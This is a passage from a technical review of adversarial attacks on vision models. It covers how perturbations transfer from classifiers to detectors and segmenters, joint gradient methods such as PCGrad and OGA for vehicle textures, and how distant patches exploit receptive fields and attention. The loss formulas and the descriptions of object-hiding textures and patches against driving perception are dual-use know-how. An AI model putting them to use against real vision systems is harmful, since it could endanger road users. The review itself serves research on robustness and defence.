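| Attack | Detection (mAP), COCO and VOC | Segmentation (mIoU), COCO and VOC | Detection, ImageNet, relative | Segmentation, ImageNet, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 26.1 | 33.6 | 19.1 | 28.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 22.8 | 30.6 | 15.6 | 25.2 |
| DIM | 18.6 | 25.9 | 11.5 | 21.8 |
| TI-DIM | 16.7 | 26.4 | 11.2 | 21.7 |
| Dispersion reduction | 12.8 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 16.9 |

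Lu and colleagues do not give clean scores for COCO and VOC, so their results on those datasets rank the attacks but do not show how much accuracy each one removed. The clean scores were probably far higher, since YOLOv3 still scored 67.5 mAP on VOC under the weakest attack.

The ImageNet columns start from a known score of 100, which a model would get if the attack did not change its output. Many of these images lack boxes and masks drawn by people, so Lu and colleagues compared each model's output under attack with its own output on the clean image. Dispersion reduction lowered the score to 7.4 for the detectors and 16.9 for the segmentation models. This scoring somewhat exaggerates the harm, because it counts every change as a loss, even one that corrects a mistake.

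The comparison between attacks is biased towards dispersion reduction, because its averages come from 100-step runs while those of the other attacks mix runs of 20 and 100 steps. If only the 100-step runs count, the best rival averages are 14.7 mAP and 23.3 mIoU, and the advantage of dispersion reduction shrinks from 3.9 points to about 2 in detection and from 5.9 to about 3 in segmentation. The introduction also reports 52% lower mAP and 31% lower mIoU than the best rival, but the original averages are about 23% lower in both tasks.

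### Is flattening the cause?

PGD was the weakest attack in the comparison, but it may be the most informative about why attacks transfer. Its loss depends only on a classifier's label. The table below gives the average ImageNet scores for PGD and dispersion reduction, using only runs with 100 steps and the same step size.

| Surrogate | Detectors, PGD | Detectors, dispersion reduction | Segmentation, PGD | Segmentation, dispersion reduction |
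|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 23.7 | 17.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 18.9 | 9.8 | 27.7 | 18.5 |

PGD noise made on VGG-16 reduced the detectors' score from 100 to 7.9, although its loss had no term for boxes or intermediate features. To change a classifier's label, noise has to change the features that lead to it, and detectors evidently depend on similar features. This supports the shared-feature account. It also means that most of the cross-task damage doesn't require flattening, which adds only 2.4 points here.

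The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the choice of attack. PGD from VGG-16 damaged the detectors more than dispersion reduction from Inception-v3. The reason isn't clear. Three of the five detectors have ResNet-50 backbones, so VGG-16 doesn't resemble the targets more closely in design. Lu and colleagues also used larger images for Inception-v3 (299 × 299 pixels, against 224 × 224 for the other two surrogates), so the networks weren't the only difference.

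The attack's effect also varied between target models. When dispersion reduction used VGG-16 as the surrogate, Faster R-CNN's relative score fell to 1.2, while YOLOv3's fell to 17.0. YOLOv3 was the only detector with a Darknet backbone, so its features may differ more from those of the surrogates, but its different detection head could also explain the gap.

Lu and colleagues report no control with random noise of the same strength, the equivalent of a size-matched control for a patch. Their comparison of surrogate models partly makes up for this. With identical settings, Faster R-CNN scored 2.8 with PGD noise from VGG-16 and 14.1 with PGD noise from Inception-v3. If any noise within the strength limit broke the detector, the two scores should have been closer.

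In a supplement to the 2020 conference version, Lu and colleagues tested flattening more directly by reducing the standard deviation among only the largest 20% of feature values instead of the whole map. On COCO, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, Faster R-CNN scored 18.1 mAP under this variant, compared with 2.9 when they flattened the whole map. This fits the idea that contrast between strong and weak features matters, because making the strong responses equal to one another still leaves them well above the weak ones. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, however, the two variants were almost equally harmful to the segmentation model DeepLabv3 (26.7 and 25.8 mIoU).

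In the supplement's tests, halving the cap from 16 to 8 levels also reduced the damage. With VGG-16 and 20 small steps, YOLOv3's mAP on COCO rose from 21.2 to 31.5 and DeepLabv3's mIoU from 20.8 to 34.4. Optimising against all three surrogates together did barely more damage than using VGG-16 alone, lowering YOLOv3's mAP from 19.8 to 19.2 and leaving Faster R-CNN's at 2.5.

### Other explanations of transfer

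Shared features explain what an attack damages, but not why some attacks transfer much better than others made on the same surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred attacks and tests many of them under common settings. Its experiments use full-image perturbations capped at 16 levels and target only classifiers.

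One explanation is that attacks overfit, meaning they exploit details found only in the surrogate. A basic attack that takes ten small steps fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, but fooled VGG-16 on only 36.5%. An attack that takes a single large step fooled ResNet-50 less often (49.2%) but VGG-16 more often (54.6%).

Overfitting explains less about transfer between tasks. Lu and colleagues ran their attacks for 20, 100 and 500 steps, and none became weaker against detectors with more steps. Dispersion reduction did more damage in 20 steps than the classifier attacks did in 500, which suggests that the classifier attacks were limited more by their objective than by the number of steps.

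Another explanation is that some noise lies in a flat region of the surrogate's loss, where slightly different noise works almost as well. Since a different model responds slightly differently to the same pixels, this noise is more likely to fool it than noise that works only at one precise setting. In Wang and colleagues' tests, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an attack called MEF, which searches for flat regions, fooled the vision transformer ViT on 68.4% of images, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM. MEF also samples many nearby images, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to flatness.

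Much like Lu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues stress features that many models share, but their results show that attacking intermediate features isn't enough by itself. ILA, which enlarges the change in one layer's features, fooled ViT on 12.8% of images, slightly fewer than MI-FGSM. BFA, which tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models use, reached 52.7%. FDAP, a later attack related to dispersion reduction, reduces the diversity of features in a transformer's middle layers. It came second to last among ten attacks with transformer surrogates, with an average success rate of 48.4%, compared with 75.6% for the best attack. Flattening features is therefore no longer among the strongest methods, at least against classifiers.

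These findings also make the 2019 results look dated. Lu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and the attacks they compared theirs against transfer poorly from such networks to transformers. Newer attacks have closed much of that gap. OPS, which averages over many random changes to the image and the noise, fooled ViT on 90.6% of images using ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

Another explanation concerns the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain many faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. They call these patterns non-robust features because a small amount of noise can reverse them. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so noise that reverses them in one network also misleads others.

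Ilyas and colleagues tested this by adding faint noise to each training image so that a classifier mistook it for a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the image as that class. To a person, the set looked like ordinary photographs with random labels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, a new classifier trained only on this set still labelled more than half of the clean test images correctly. Guessing would get 10% right. The noise must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the chosen class.

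Preetum Nakkiran (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* that not all adversarial noise contains useful patterns. He constructed adversarial images that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new classifier trained on them learned almost nothing useful about real images. Some attacks therefore exploit quirks of one network. This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but fits their account of transfer, because the noise that failed to transfer also lacked useful patterns.

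Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise an objection that matters more for transfer across tasks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they found that non-robust features which help networks trained on labels are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. If these features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training, noise that exploits them should transfer less well between networks trained in different ways. Ilyas and colleagues used only classifiers, so their experiments can't settle this.

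The accounts also predict different failures. Flattening removes evidence, so objects should disappear from a model's output. Reversing non-robust features adds evidence for something else, so it should produce wrong labels. In Lu and colleagues' sample images, dispersion reduction mostly makes objects vanish, but a few samples can't show how common each failure is. Counting missing and mislabelled objects would be a better test.

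### Why a patch has a harder job

Kumar and Agarwal's classification patches lowered the mAP of five detectors by only 8% to 9%. PGD noise made on a classifier lowered the relative score of the five detectors in Lu and colleagues' ImageNet test by about 92%. Both attacks were transferred from classification to detection, so the change of task alone can't explain the patches' small effect. The attacks differed in how much of the image they changed and whether the attacker adapted them to each image.

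The size of the area matters because each value in a convolutional network's feature map depends only on a window of pixels. In the VGG-16 layer that Lu and colleagues attacked, the window is 40 × 40 pixels. A 50 × 50 patch on a 224 × 224 image, the size that Pintor and colleagues used, overlaps the windows of about 16% of the positions in that layer. The patch leaves the values at the other 84% unchanged. Even if it flattened every feature within its reach, an object elsewhere in the image would still stand out at that layer. Deeper layers have larger windows, so a patch can influence more of the map there, but only through features that the rest of the image also affects.

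Full-image noise avoids this limit, and Lu and colleagues also computed new noise for each image. A printed patch usually has to work on many images, and Shrestha and colleagues' decals lost most of their effect when they had to do so.

Because a patch's pixels can take any value, it may produce much larger feature values than faint noise can. Very large values in one place raise the dispersion of the whole feature map, so a strong patch may do the opposite of dispersion reduction. In that case, flattened features wouldn't explain its effect, though the patch could still upset several tasks by disturbing features they share.

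The closest that Lu and colleagues come to a patch is a test in which they confined the noise to a box of half the image's height and half its width. They placed the box where the surrogate's features were strongest. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, this noise did almost as much damage on COCO as noise over the whole image, as the targets' remaining scores show:

| Target | Noise over the whole image | Noise inside the box |
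|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (mAP) | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| RetinaNet (mAP) | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Faster R-CNN (mAP) | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Mask R-CNN (mAP) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| DeepLabv3 (mIoU) | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| FCN (mIoU) | 14.2 | 14.9 |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, confining the noise to the box weakened it more, and Faster R-CNN's mAP rose from 10.5 to 15.5. An attack on several tasks therefore doesn't have to cover the whole image. But the box covers about a quarter of the image, five times the share that Pintor and colleagues' patches cover, and its position probably puts it over the main objects. Lu and colleagues don't report separate scores for objects inside and outside the box, so we can't tell from this test whether the noise harmed anything it didn't cover.

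## What is gained by training one attack against several tasks?

An attacker who knows which tasks a system performs can optimise one attack against a surrogate model for each task, rather than rely on transfer between tasks. In the most detailed test so far, which used an adversarial texture covering a whole vehicle, this did far more damage to the added task than an attack made only on detectors. Detectors were only a few points more accurate than under the detector-only attack. The result depended heavily on how the attacker combined the models' gradients.

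### How gradients conflict

The simplest joint attack adds up the surrogates' losses and follows the gradient of the sum. This can go wrong because a pixel change that worsens one model's predictions may improve another's.

Suppose a patch has only two pixels, and the attacker wants to fool a detector and a depth model. The change that hurts the detector fastest is a = (2, 0), which brightens the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged. For the depth model it is b = (−1, 1), which darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. The sum is (1, 1), in which the two changes to the first pixel partly cancel.

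For a small step, the damage to a model is roughly proportional to the dot product of the step and that model's vector. For the step (1, 1), the dot product is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2 for the detector and 1×(−1) + 1×1 = 0 for the depth model, so the joint attack makes no progress against the depth model.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative, as it is here (a·b = −2). Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

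a′ = a − (a·b / b·b) b = (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1)

b′ = b − (a·b / a·a) a = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum is (1, 2). Its dot products are 2 with a and 1 with b, so the step now hurts both models.

Yu and colleagues designed PCGrad for training a network on several tasks, where the vectors describe changes to the network's weights. They point out that conflict between gradients does no harm by itself, since the plain sum is still the right direction for the total loss. It does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and harms the other task more. With more than two tasks, PCGrad also relies on projecting in random order, which *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) takes as a sign that removing the conflicting part isn't always correct.

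A joint attack can be weaker even when the tasks do not conflict. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) analysed full-image perturbations against M tasks whose gradients are unrelated and similar in size. The average of M such gradients is shorter than each one by a factor of about √M. With four tasks, a small perturbation therefore raises the average loss about half as much as it could raise the loss of one task. If every pair of gradients has a correlation of ρ, their formula puts the joint increase at √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M) times the single-task increase, which is 0.79 times for four tasks and ρ = 0.5. The analysis assumes tiny changes to the image, so it applies less directly to patches and textures, whose pixels can change freely.

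### A vehicle texture trained on several models

The most detailed recent test is in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind DPatch. Their framework, JMOF, optimises an adversarial texture for a vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA. At each step, a renderer paints the texture onto the vehicle, the surrogate models process the image, and the gradients pass back through the renderer to the texture. The images show the vehicle from all sides, at distances of 5 to 40 metres and in four kinds of light. The group optimised the texture at 60 locations and tested it at 20 others.

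For detectors, an output loss takes every box that overlaps the vehicle with an IoU above 0.3, whatever its label. If Sᵢ is the confidence of box i, the loss is

L_det = (log Σ exp(Sᵢ))²

Minimizing this loss lowers the confidence of every box, and the gradient is larger for boxes with higher confidence. If two boxes have confidences of 0.9 and 0.2, the first receives about two thirds of the total gradient.

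A feature loss takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the features within the vehicle's outline at each of several network layers. It computes log(1 + μ² + σ) for each layer, leaving aside a tiny constant, and averages the results. This resembles dispersion reduction, but it acts only on the vehicle and also pushes the mean towards zero. A third loss smooths the texture, because cameras at varying distances and angles lose fine detail.

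To attack a segmentation model, Liu and colleagues replace the output loss with the average probability that the model gives to "vehicle" on the vehicle's pixels. For a depth model, they minimise the average of 1/D over those pixels, where D is the predicted distance. Raising the predicted distance from 10 to 50 metres lowers this term from 0.1 to 0.02. They use no feature loss for the depth model, arguing that depth networks rely on the overall layout of a scene and recover from local disturbances. They report no test of this choice.

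### How JMOF combines the gradients

JMOF's method for combining gradients is called Orthogonal Gradient Alignment (OGA). It works as follows:

1. Divide the texture into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, because two models may disagree about the car's door but agree about its roof.
2. In each tile, put the models' gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix G, and decompose GᵀG into VΣVᵀ, where V holds its eigenvectors and Σ its eigenvalues.
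3. Replace G with √λ̄ · G V Σ^(−1/2) Vᵀ, where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue. The new columns are at right angles to each other and equal in length.
4. Add the new columns, giving more weight to models that are harder to fool.

*E2E-MFD* (2024) uses a step similar to the third to train a network on two tasks. The reason it gives is that gradients at right angles and of equal length do not conflict or dominate one another.

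In the two-pixel example, OGA turns a into about (1.64, 0.55) and b into (−0.55, 1.64). With equal weights, their sum points in the direction (1, 2), which happens to match PCGrad's. But if the detector gets a weight of 0.9 and the depth model 0.1, the update becomes (1.42, 0.66). Its dot product with b is −0.77, so the step again works against the attack on the depth model. OGA therefore doesn't guarantee progress against every model.

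Liu and colleagues also write that OGA takes shorter steps where gradients conflict strongly, but their formula doesn't imply this. The length of the new columns depends only on the lengths of the original gradients, so for fixed weights the angle between those gradients doesn't affect the step size.

### Results for segmentation and depth

In the segmentation test, every texture had two surrogates. One was the detector Swin-T, and the other was either the detector YOLOv3 or the segmentation model KNet. The table gives average precision (AP) for detection and IoU for segmentation, so lower scores mean a stronger attack.

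| Model tested | Normal car | Texture made on Swin-T and YOLOv3, OGA | Texture made on Swin-T and KNet, plain sum | Texture made on Swin-T and KNet, OGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T (AP) | 93.78 | 41.49 | 57.12 | 46.59 |
| Dino-C (AP) | 80.67 | 16.56 | 37.42 | 24.16 |
| Cascade R-CNN (AP) | 89.77 | 21.84 | 41.22 | 28.84 |
| KNet (IoU) | 83.80 | 71.39 | 59.35 | 37.91 |
| SAN (IoU) | 84.41 | 80.44 | 77.63 | 63.20 |
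| MaskFormer (IoU) | 85.14 | 54.66 | 36.57 | 27.05 |

The texture made using only detectors lowered the segmentation IoU of MaskFormer by 30 points but that of SAN by only 4. Liu and colleagues didn't test a car with a random or ordinary bright pattern, so SAN's small loss may come from the unusual paint alone. MaskFormer's loss is harder to explain that way, but without such a control we can't tell how much of it the optimisation caused.

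Replacing YOLOv3 with KNet as a surrogate made the texture much stronger against all three segmentation models. KNet's fall to 37.91 is therefore a white-box result. SAN and MaskFormer, which were not surrogates, lost a further 17 and 28 points, so training against one segmentation model helped against others. The two OGA textures used the same number of surrogates and combined gradients in the same way, so the gain must come from changing the surrogate and its loss function.

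However, the attack became weaker on detection, with AP rising by 5 points on Swin-T, 8 on Dino-C and 7 on Cascade R-CNN. Some of that rise may come from dropping YOLOv3 rather than from adding another task.

With a plain sum of gradients, the same pair of surrogates did worse on all six models. For SAN, nearly all the benefit of joint training disappeared. An attacker who added the losses would have gained 3 points on SAN and lost 16 to 21 points on the detectors.

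For depth, Liu and colleagues paired Swin-T with DPT, a transformer that estimates distance from a single image. They measured the difference between the depth estimates for the textured car and the normal car, but gave no unit.

| Surrogates, method | Swin-T (AP) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T and YOLOv3, OGA | 41.49 | 7.92 |
| Swin-T and DPT, plain sum | 64.54 | 20.42 |
| Swin-T and DPT, OGA | 46.13 | 56.68 |

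The error grew about sevenfold when DPT was added to the training. DPT is the only depth model that Liu and colleagues name, so this result shows that one texture can fool a known detector and a known depth model together. It is not evidence that the texture would fool a depth model the attacker had never seen.

All these cross-task tests took place in the simulator. Liu and colleagues also applied a printed texture to a 1:18 scale model car and photographed it, but tested the photographs only on detectors. The attack pushed the detectors' confidence below 50% in 65.71% of cases on surrogates, 72.76% on convolutional networks and 70.63% on transformers. These rates are roughly 10 points lower than in simulation.

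### Which parts of the method matter

Liu and colleagues removed one loss at a time and measured the success rate against detectors, again counting a confidence below 50% as a success.

| Version | Surrogates | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Without feature loss | 57.91% | 68.75% | 64.93% |
| Without output loss | 40.71% | 41.68% | 46.95% |
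| Without smoothing loss | 63.67% | 67.90% | 66.45% |

Flattening features was a useful addition but a weak attack by itself. In Lu and colleagues' tests, however, flattening alone beat attacks aimed at a classifier's output. Those tests used noise that was computed separately for each image and could alter every pixel. A single texture has to work from many viewpoints and can alter only the car. JMOF's output loss also targets detection directly, whereas the earlier attacks on a classifier's output could use only its label.

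The feature loss doesn't seem especially important for transfer either. Removing it weakened the attack more on the surrogates than on unseen detectors, and removing the smoothing loss weakened the attack about as much on convolutional detectors. Liu and colleagues tested this only on detectors, so their comparison doesn't show how much the feature loss helps fool segmentation models.

Dividing the texture into tiles made OGA more successful against other convolutional detectors. Success was 82.08% when Liu and colleagues aligned the gradients within tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, compared with 70.95% when they aligned them over the whole texture at once. Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels did no better and nearly tripled the optimisation time.

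It is less certain that OGA works by removing conflict. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity between different detectors' gradients, but not between a detector's gradient and that of KNet or DPT. OGA also equalises the gradients' lengths, which helps if one model's gradient dominates the other's. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) reports that dominance, not conflict, was the main problem in its own attacks.

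*DRIFT* (2026) gives better evidence for conflict. It trains a local patch against robot-control models that refine each action in several steps, and the patch must disrupt several of these steps at once. Replacing the plain sum of gradients with PCGrad, which removes conflict by projection but doesn't equalise the gradients' lengths, raised the attack's success rate from 77% to 100% for five steps and from 14.9% to 30.9% for ten. These conflicts were between steps of one model, so the result shows that conflict can weaken a patch but not how often tasks conflict. The low rate for ten steps also suggests that projection can't repair severe conflict.

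### Other joint attacks on detection, segmentation and depth

Gradient conflict seems to matter much less when the attacker can change the whole image. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked a detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately. They had full access to both models and computed full-image perturbations, capped at 16 brightness levels, for driving photographs. Their joint attack simply added the two losses.

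| Attack | Detector (mAP) | Instance segmentation (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| On the detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| On segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The joint attack was slightly weaker on each of the two models than the attack made for that model alone, as Mao and colleagues' analysis predicts, but the scores were so close to zero that the difference hardly matters. An attacker who can adjust every pixel for each image probably has enough freedom to satisfy both losses. JMOF's texture has much less freedom because it has to work across many views and on models outside the training set.

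Joint training can also help when the attacker wants a separate perturbation for each task. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) trained one generator to produce full-image perturbations against a single network that used a shared encoder for segmentation, depth and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). In most cases, the jointly trained generator beat generators trained for one task. The tasks shared what the generator learned, but each had its own perturbation, which avoids much of the conflict that arises when all tasks must share the same noise.

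*BiTAA* (Zhang, 2025) combines detection and depth in one attack, with a full-image version and a patch version. The attack lowers detection performance and pushes depth estimates in a direction the attacker chooses. Zhang also reports a clear difference between transfer from detection to depth and the reverse, which a single transfer score for the pair of tasks would hide.

Joint training has worked less well for local patches. Shrestha and colleagues' roof decals barely affected detectors, even though one of the two surrogate models was a detector. JMOF's texture, which covers the whole car, greatly reduced the performance of unseen detectors. The larger area is a likely reason for the difference, but the studies also used different viewpoints, surrogates and losses, and JMOF's results don't subtract the effect of a harmless texture.

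JMOF's results also don't show whether training on two tasks helps against a third. Liu and colleagues could test this by measuring DPT's depth error on the texture trained against Swin-T and KNet. If the error rose well above the 7.92 caused by the detector-only texture, joint training would be finding weaknesses that extend beyond the two training tasks. If it stayed the same, an attacker would need a surrogate model for every task the system performs.

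## How can a patch affect objects it does not touch?

A patch in the corner of an image can make a detector miss an aeroplane on the other side, because modern vision models combine information from distant parts of the image before they label anything. How far the patch's effect extends depends mainly on how the model combines that information. The experiments show these effects within single models, but they give little reason to think that context helps a patch transfer from one task to another.

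### Position, co-occurrence and named relations

The word "relation" can refer to position, co-occurrence or a named relation. Position is where one region lies relative to another, whatever the regions contain. Co-occurrence is how often two kinds of object, such as keyboards and monitors, appear in the same image. A named relation, such as "riding" or "on", describes what connects two particular objects. Co-occurrence doesn't imply a particular named relation, since a person and a horse can appear in the same photograph without the person riding the horse.

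A network's architecture determines which positions can influence each other, while co-occurrence is learned from the training images. A model trained on thousands of images of keyboards in front of monitors can use a monitor as evidence for a keyboard. Only models trained to predict named relations, such as scene graph generators, output them. Attackers can target those outputs directly, but the attacks below work through position and co-occurrence.

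Researchers also use the word "context" in different ways. *Connecting the Dots* (2020), which uses context to detect attacks, groups the co-occurrence of objects with their relative position and size. It uses "spatial context" only for agreement between neighbouring parts of one object. Other researchers use "spatial context" for everything in the image outside an object's box.

### How influence crosses an image

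In a convolutional network, each feature value depends on a window of input pixels, called its receptive field, which widens with depth. At full resolution, each 3 × 3 filter adds two pixels to the window's width. After the network has halved the map's resolution once, each filter adds four pixels, and after two halvings it adds eight. In VGG-16, which takes images 224 pixels wide, the window is 40 pixels wide after seven convolutional layers, 92 after ten and 196 after thirteen. Each value in the last convolutional layer can therefore depend on most of the image.

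The window sets the maximum distance at which a pixel can affect the output, but more distant pixels within it tend to have less influence because fewer paths connect them to the output. The learned weights matter too. Suppose two layers of filters, each three pixels wide, process a single row of pixels. Each output value depends on five pixels, and the middle pixel reaches it by three paths, while each of the outermost pixels reaches it by only one.

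Attention provides a more direct route. A transformer divides the image into tokens, each representing a small region, and computes a query, a key and a value for each token. These are lists of numbers. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value goes into token i's output:

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m), output_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

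Real models also divide the scores by a constant. Suppose a token on a car has the query (2, 1), and the image has only four tokens. The attacker places a patch on the corner token, which changes that token's key from (1, −2) to (2, 1):

| Token | Key | Score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Road | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Sky | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
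| Corner | (1, −2), then (2, 1) | 0, then 5 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

If the car token's value contributes 10 units of evidence for "car" and the other values contribute none, the output falls from 6.1 units to 0.5. The car's pixels have not changed. Distance doesn't appear in the formula, so the corner could be next to the car or at the far end of the image. (Models do add information about position to the tokens, so position can affect the scores indirectly.)

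One patch can also draw attention from many tokens. A pedestrian token with the query (1.5, 1.5) would give the patch 90% of its weight, because its query points in nearly the same direction as the car's. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Give Me Your Attention* that the queries in trained transformers often form one cluster and the keys another. An attacker who moves one key into the query cluster makes that key the best match for most queries.

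Ordinary patch attacks tend not to exploit this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in most layers the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so an attack on the final output mainly changes the values. They instead optimised the patch to raise its attention scores before the exponential step.

### A corner patch that hides objects elsewhere

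Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested whether a patch could hide objects it didn't cover. They attacked YOLOv2, a convolutional detector, with full access to its weights. The patch measured 100 × 100 pixels, just under 6% of the image, and stayed in the top-left corner. For each object class, they used only images where the patch overlapped no object of that class.

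The loss lowered the chosen class's score at the true locations of objects in that class. Saha and colleagues also excluded false boxes at the patch itself from the evaluation. Otherwise, a patch could lower the evaluation score by looking like an object, which would not show that it affects distant objects.

Patches optimised separately for each image cut mAP from 76.04 to 55.42. With a white patch in the same place, mAP was 76.33, and with random noise it was 76.20, so the optimised pattern caused the loss. Universal patches, one for each class, had a similar effect on new images, lowering mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. On street scenes from the KITTI dataset, universal patches cut average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

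The effect varied greatly between classes. The universal patch for aeroplanes cut their average precision from 79.25 to 29.66, while the one for dining tables cut theirs only from 77.39 to 77.12. These differences don't show whether the patches exploited learned associations between objects and scenes. Detectors may rely on the sky to recognise aeroplanes, but chairs and plates should be just as informative about dining tables.

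A modified network gives clearer evidence that patches affect distant objects through the detector's wide receptive field. Saha and colleagues replaced the later filters of YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters, which cannot widen the receptive field. This network scored 59.55 mAP on clean images and 59.57 with patches made against it, so the attack no longer worked. The change also lowered mAP on clean images by 17 points.

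Their main defence, Grad-Defense, keeps the wide receptive field but penalises detections during training if their scores depend on features outside the object's box. The defended model's mAP was 76.09 on clean images and 64.84 under attack, so the patch still lowered it by about 11 points. Training on images with objects pasted into unrelated scenes reduced the drop to 5 points, but clean mAP fell to 65.67.

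Defences that detected the patch or blurred the image failed once attackers optimised patches against them. A network trained to spot patches was right 98.27% of the time, but only 5.54% of the time after Saha and colleagues optimised patches to evade it. Blurring the image restored mAP to 71.53, but patches trained with the blur applied lowered it to 53.25.

### Distance and architecture in segmentation

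Saha and colleagues kept the patch in one corner and didn't measure how its effect changed with distance. Nakka and Salzmann (2019) measured this for segmentation in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. They tried to make the network give cars and other moving objects the label of the nearest background, such as road, while changing only pixels belonging to static things.

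Their attack added noise of limited magnitude to the static parts of each image instead of using a patch. They had full access to the network and could alter every static pixel beyond a minimum distance from the moving objects. The table gives the share of the objects' pixels to which the network assigned the chosen wrong label. The attack stopped when this share reached 90%, so 90% is the maximum possible value.

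| Network | Clean mIoU | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN is the oldest and simplest of the five. PSPNet summarises features over large regions and adds the summaries to the features at each position, while PSANet and DANet connect distant positions directly. All four use a ResNet backbone, so the contrast between them probably comes from the components added after it.

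Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to such attacks, but their figures suggest that accuracy matters less than how far across the image a network draws on context. DANet was only one point more accurate than FCN, but the attack from 50 pixels away fooled it on 81% of the pixels, compared with 2% for FCN. DRN was less accurate than FCN and still more vulnerable.

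They also trained universal patches for the centre of the image. The change to each pixel was still capped, but the cap was much looser than for faint noise. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed the labels of 60% of all pixels in PSANet, 11% in PSPNet and 4% in FCN. At 9% of the image, the figures were 90%, 83% and 18%. These figures include pixels under the patch, so many of the changed labels in FCN may have been there.

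As a defence, Nakka and Salzmann compared the features at each position with the normal range for each class, and trained a small classifier to flag positions that looked abnormal. They measured its performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For universal patches, it scored 0.92 to 1.00 at telling attacked images from clean ones, and 0.89 to 0.98 at locating the mislabelled pixels. An attacker might be able to optimise against this detector, as Saha and colleagues did against their own.

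In *SwitchPatch*, the object that triggers the patch also had less effect the farther it was from the stop sign. The success rate on YOLOv5 fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the distance grew, and beyond 30 centimetres the effect was negligible. The paper attributes this partly to the limited receptive field and partly to training with too few trigger positions, but the test can't show how much each contributed.

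### Are transformers more open to distant patches?

How a patch affects objects it does not touch depends on the kind of attention the model uses. In DETR, a detector that passes the features of a convolutional backbone through a transformer, every token can attend to every other. Lovisotto and colleagues report that patches covering 0.5% of the image cut DETR's mAP on COCO to below 3 when attackers had full access to the model and knew where the patch would be. A patch that small covers very few of the objects, so most of the harm must have come from its influence on the rest of the image.

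Newer detectors such as Deformable DETR and DINO (not the backbone family of the same name) use deformable attention. Each query reads from only a few positions, which the model computes from the query itself. A patch elsewhere in the image can affect a query through this attention only if the query reads from it. Alam and colleagues (2023) found in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* that earlier attention attacks did not transfer to such models. They then used two patches, one to make queries read from the other, which contained the noise that caused the error.

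Deformable attention is still vulnerable in other ways. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) optimised a full-image perturbation to disrupt the attention weights of tokens on objects, without any term for the detector's output. With changes capped at 8 brightness levels, the perturbation cut the mAP of one DETR model from 42.1 to 0.97 and that of a DINO model from 56.8 to 1.44. It changes the objects' own pixels, so it can alter their queries directly, whereas a distant patch can do so only after an earlier layer has carried its influence to the object. The result therefore doesn't show that deformable models are equally vulnerable to distant patches.

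In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) compared six convolutional segmentation networks with SegFormer, a transformer. They optimised a patch for each model and placed it in the centre of street scenes, where it covered 1.9% of the image. Their control was a patch of random pixels. The last column of the table gives each model's lowest score under a patch optimised for one of the other six.

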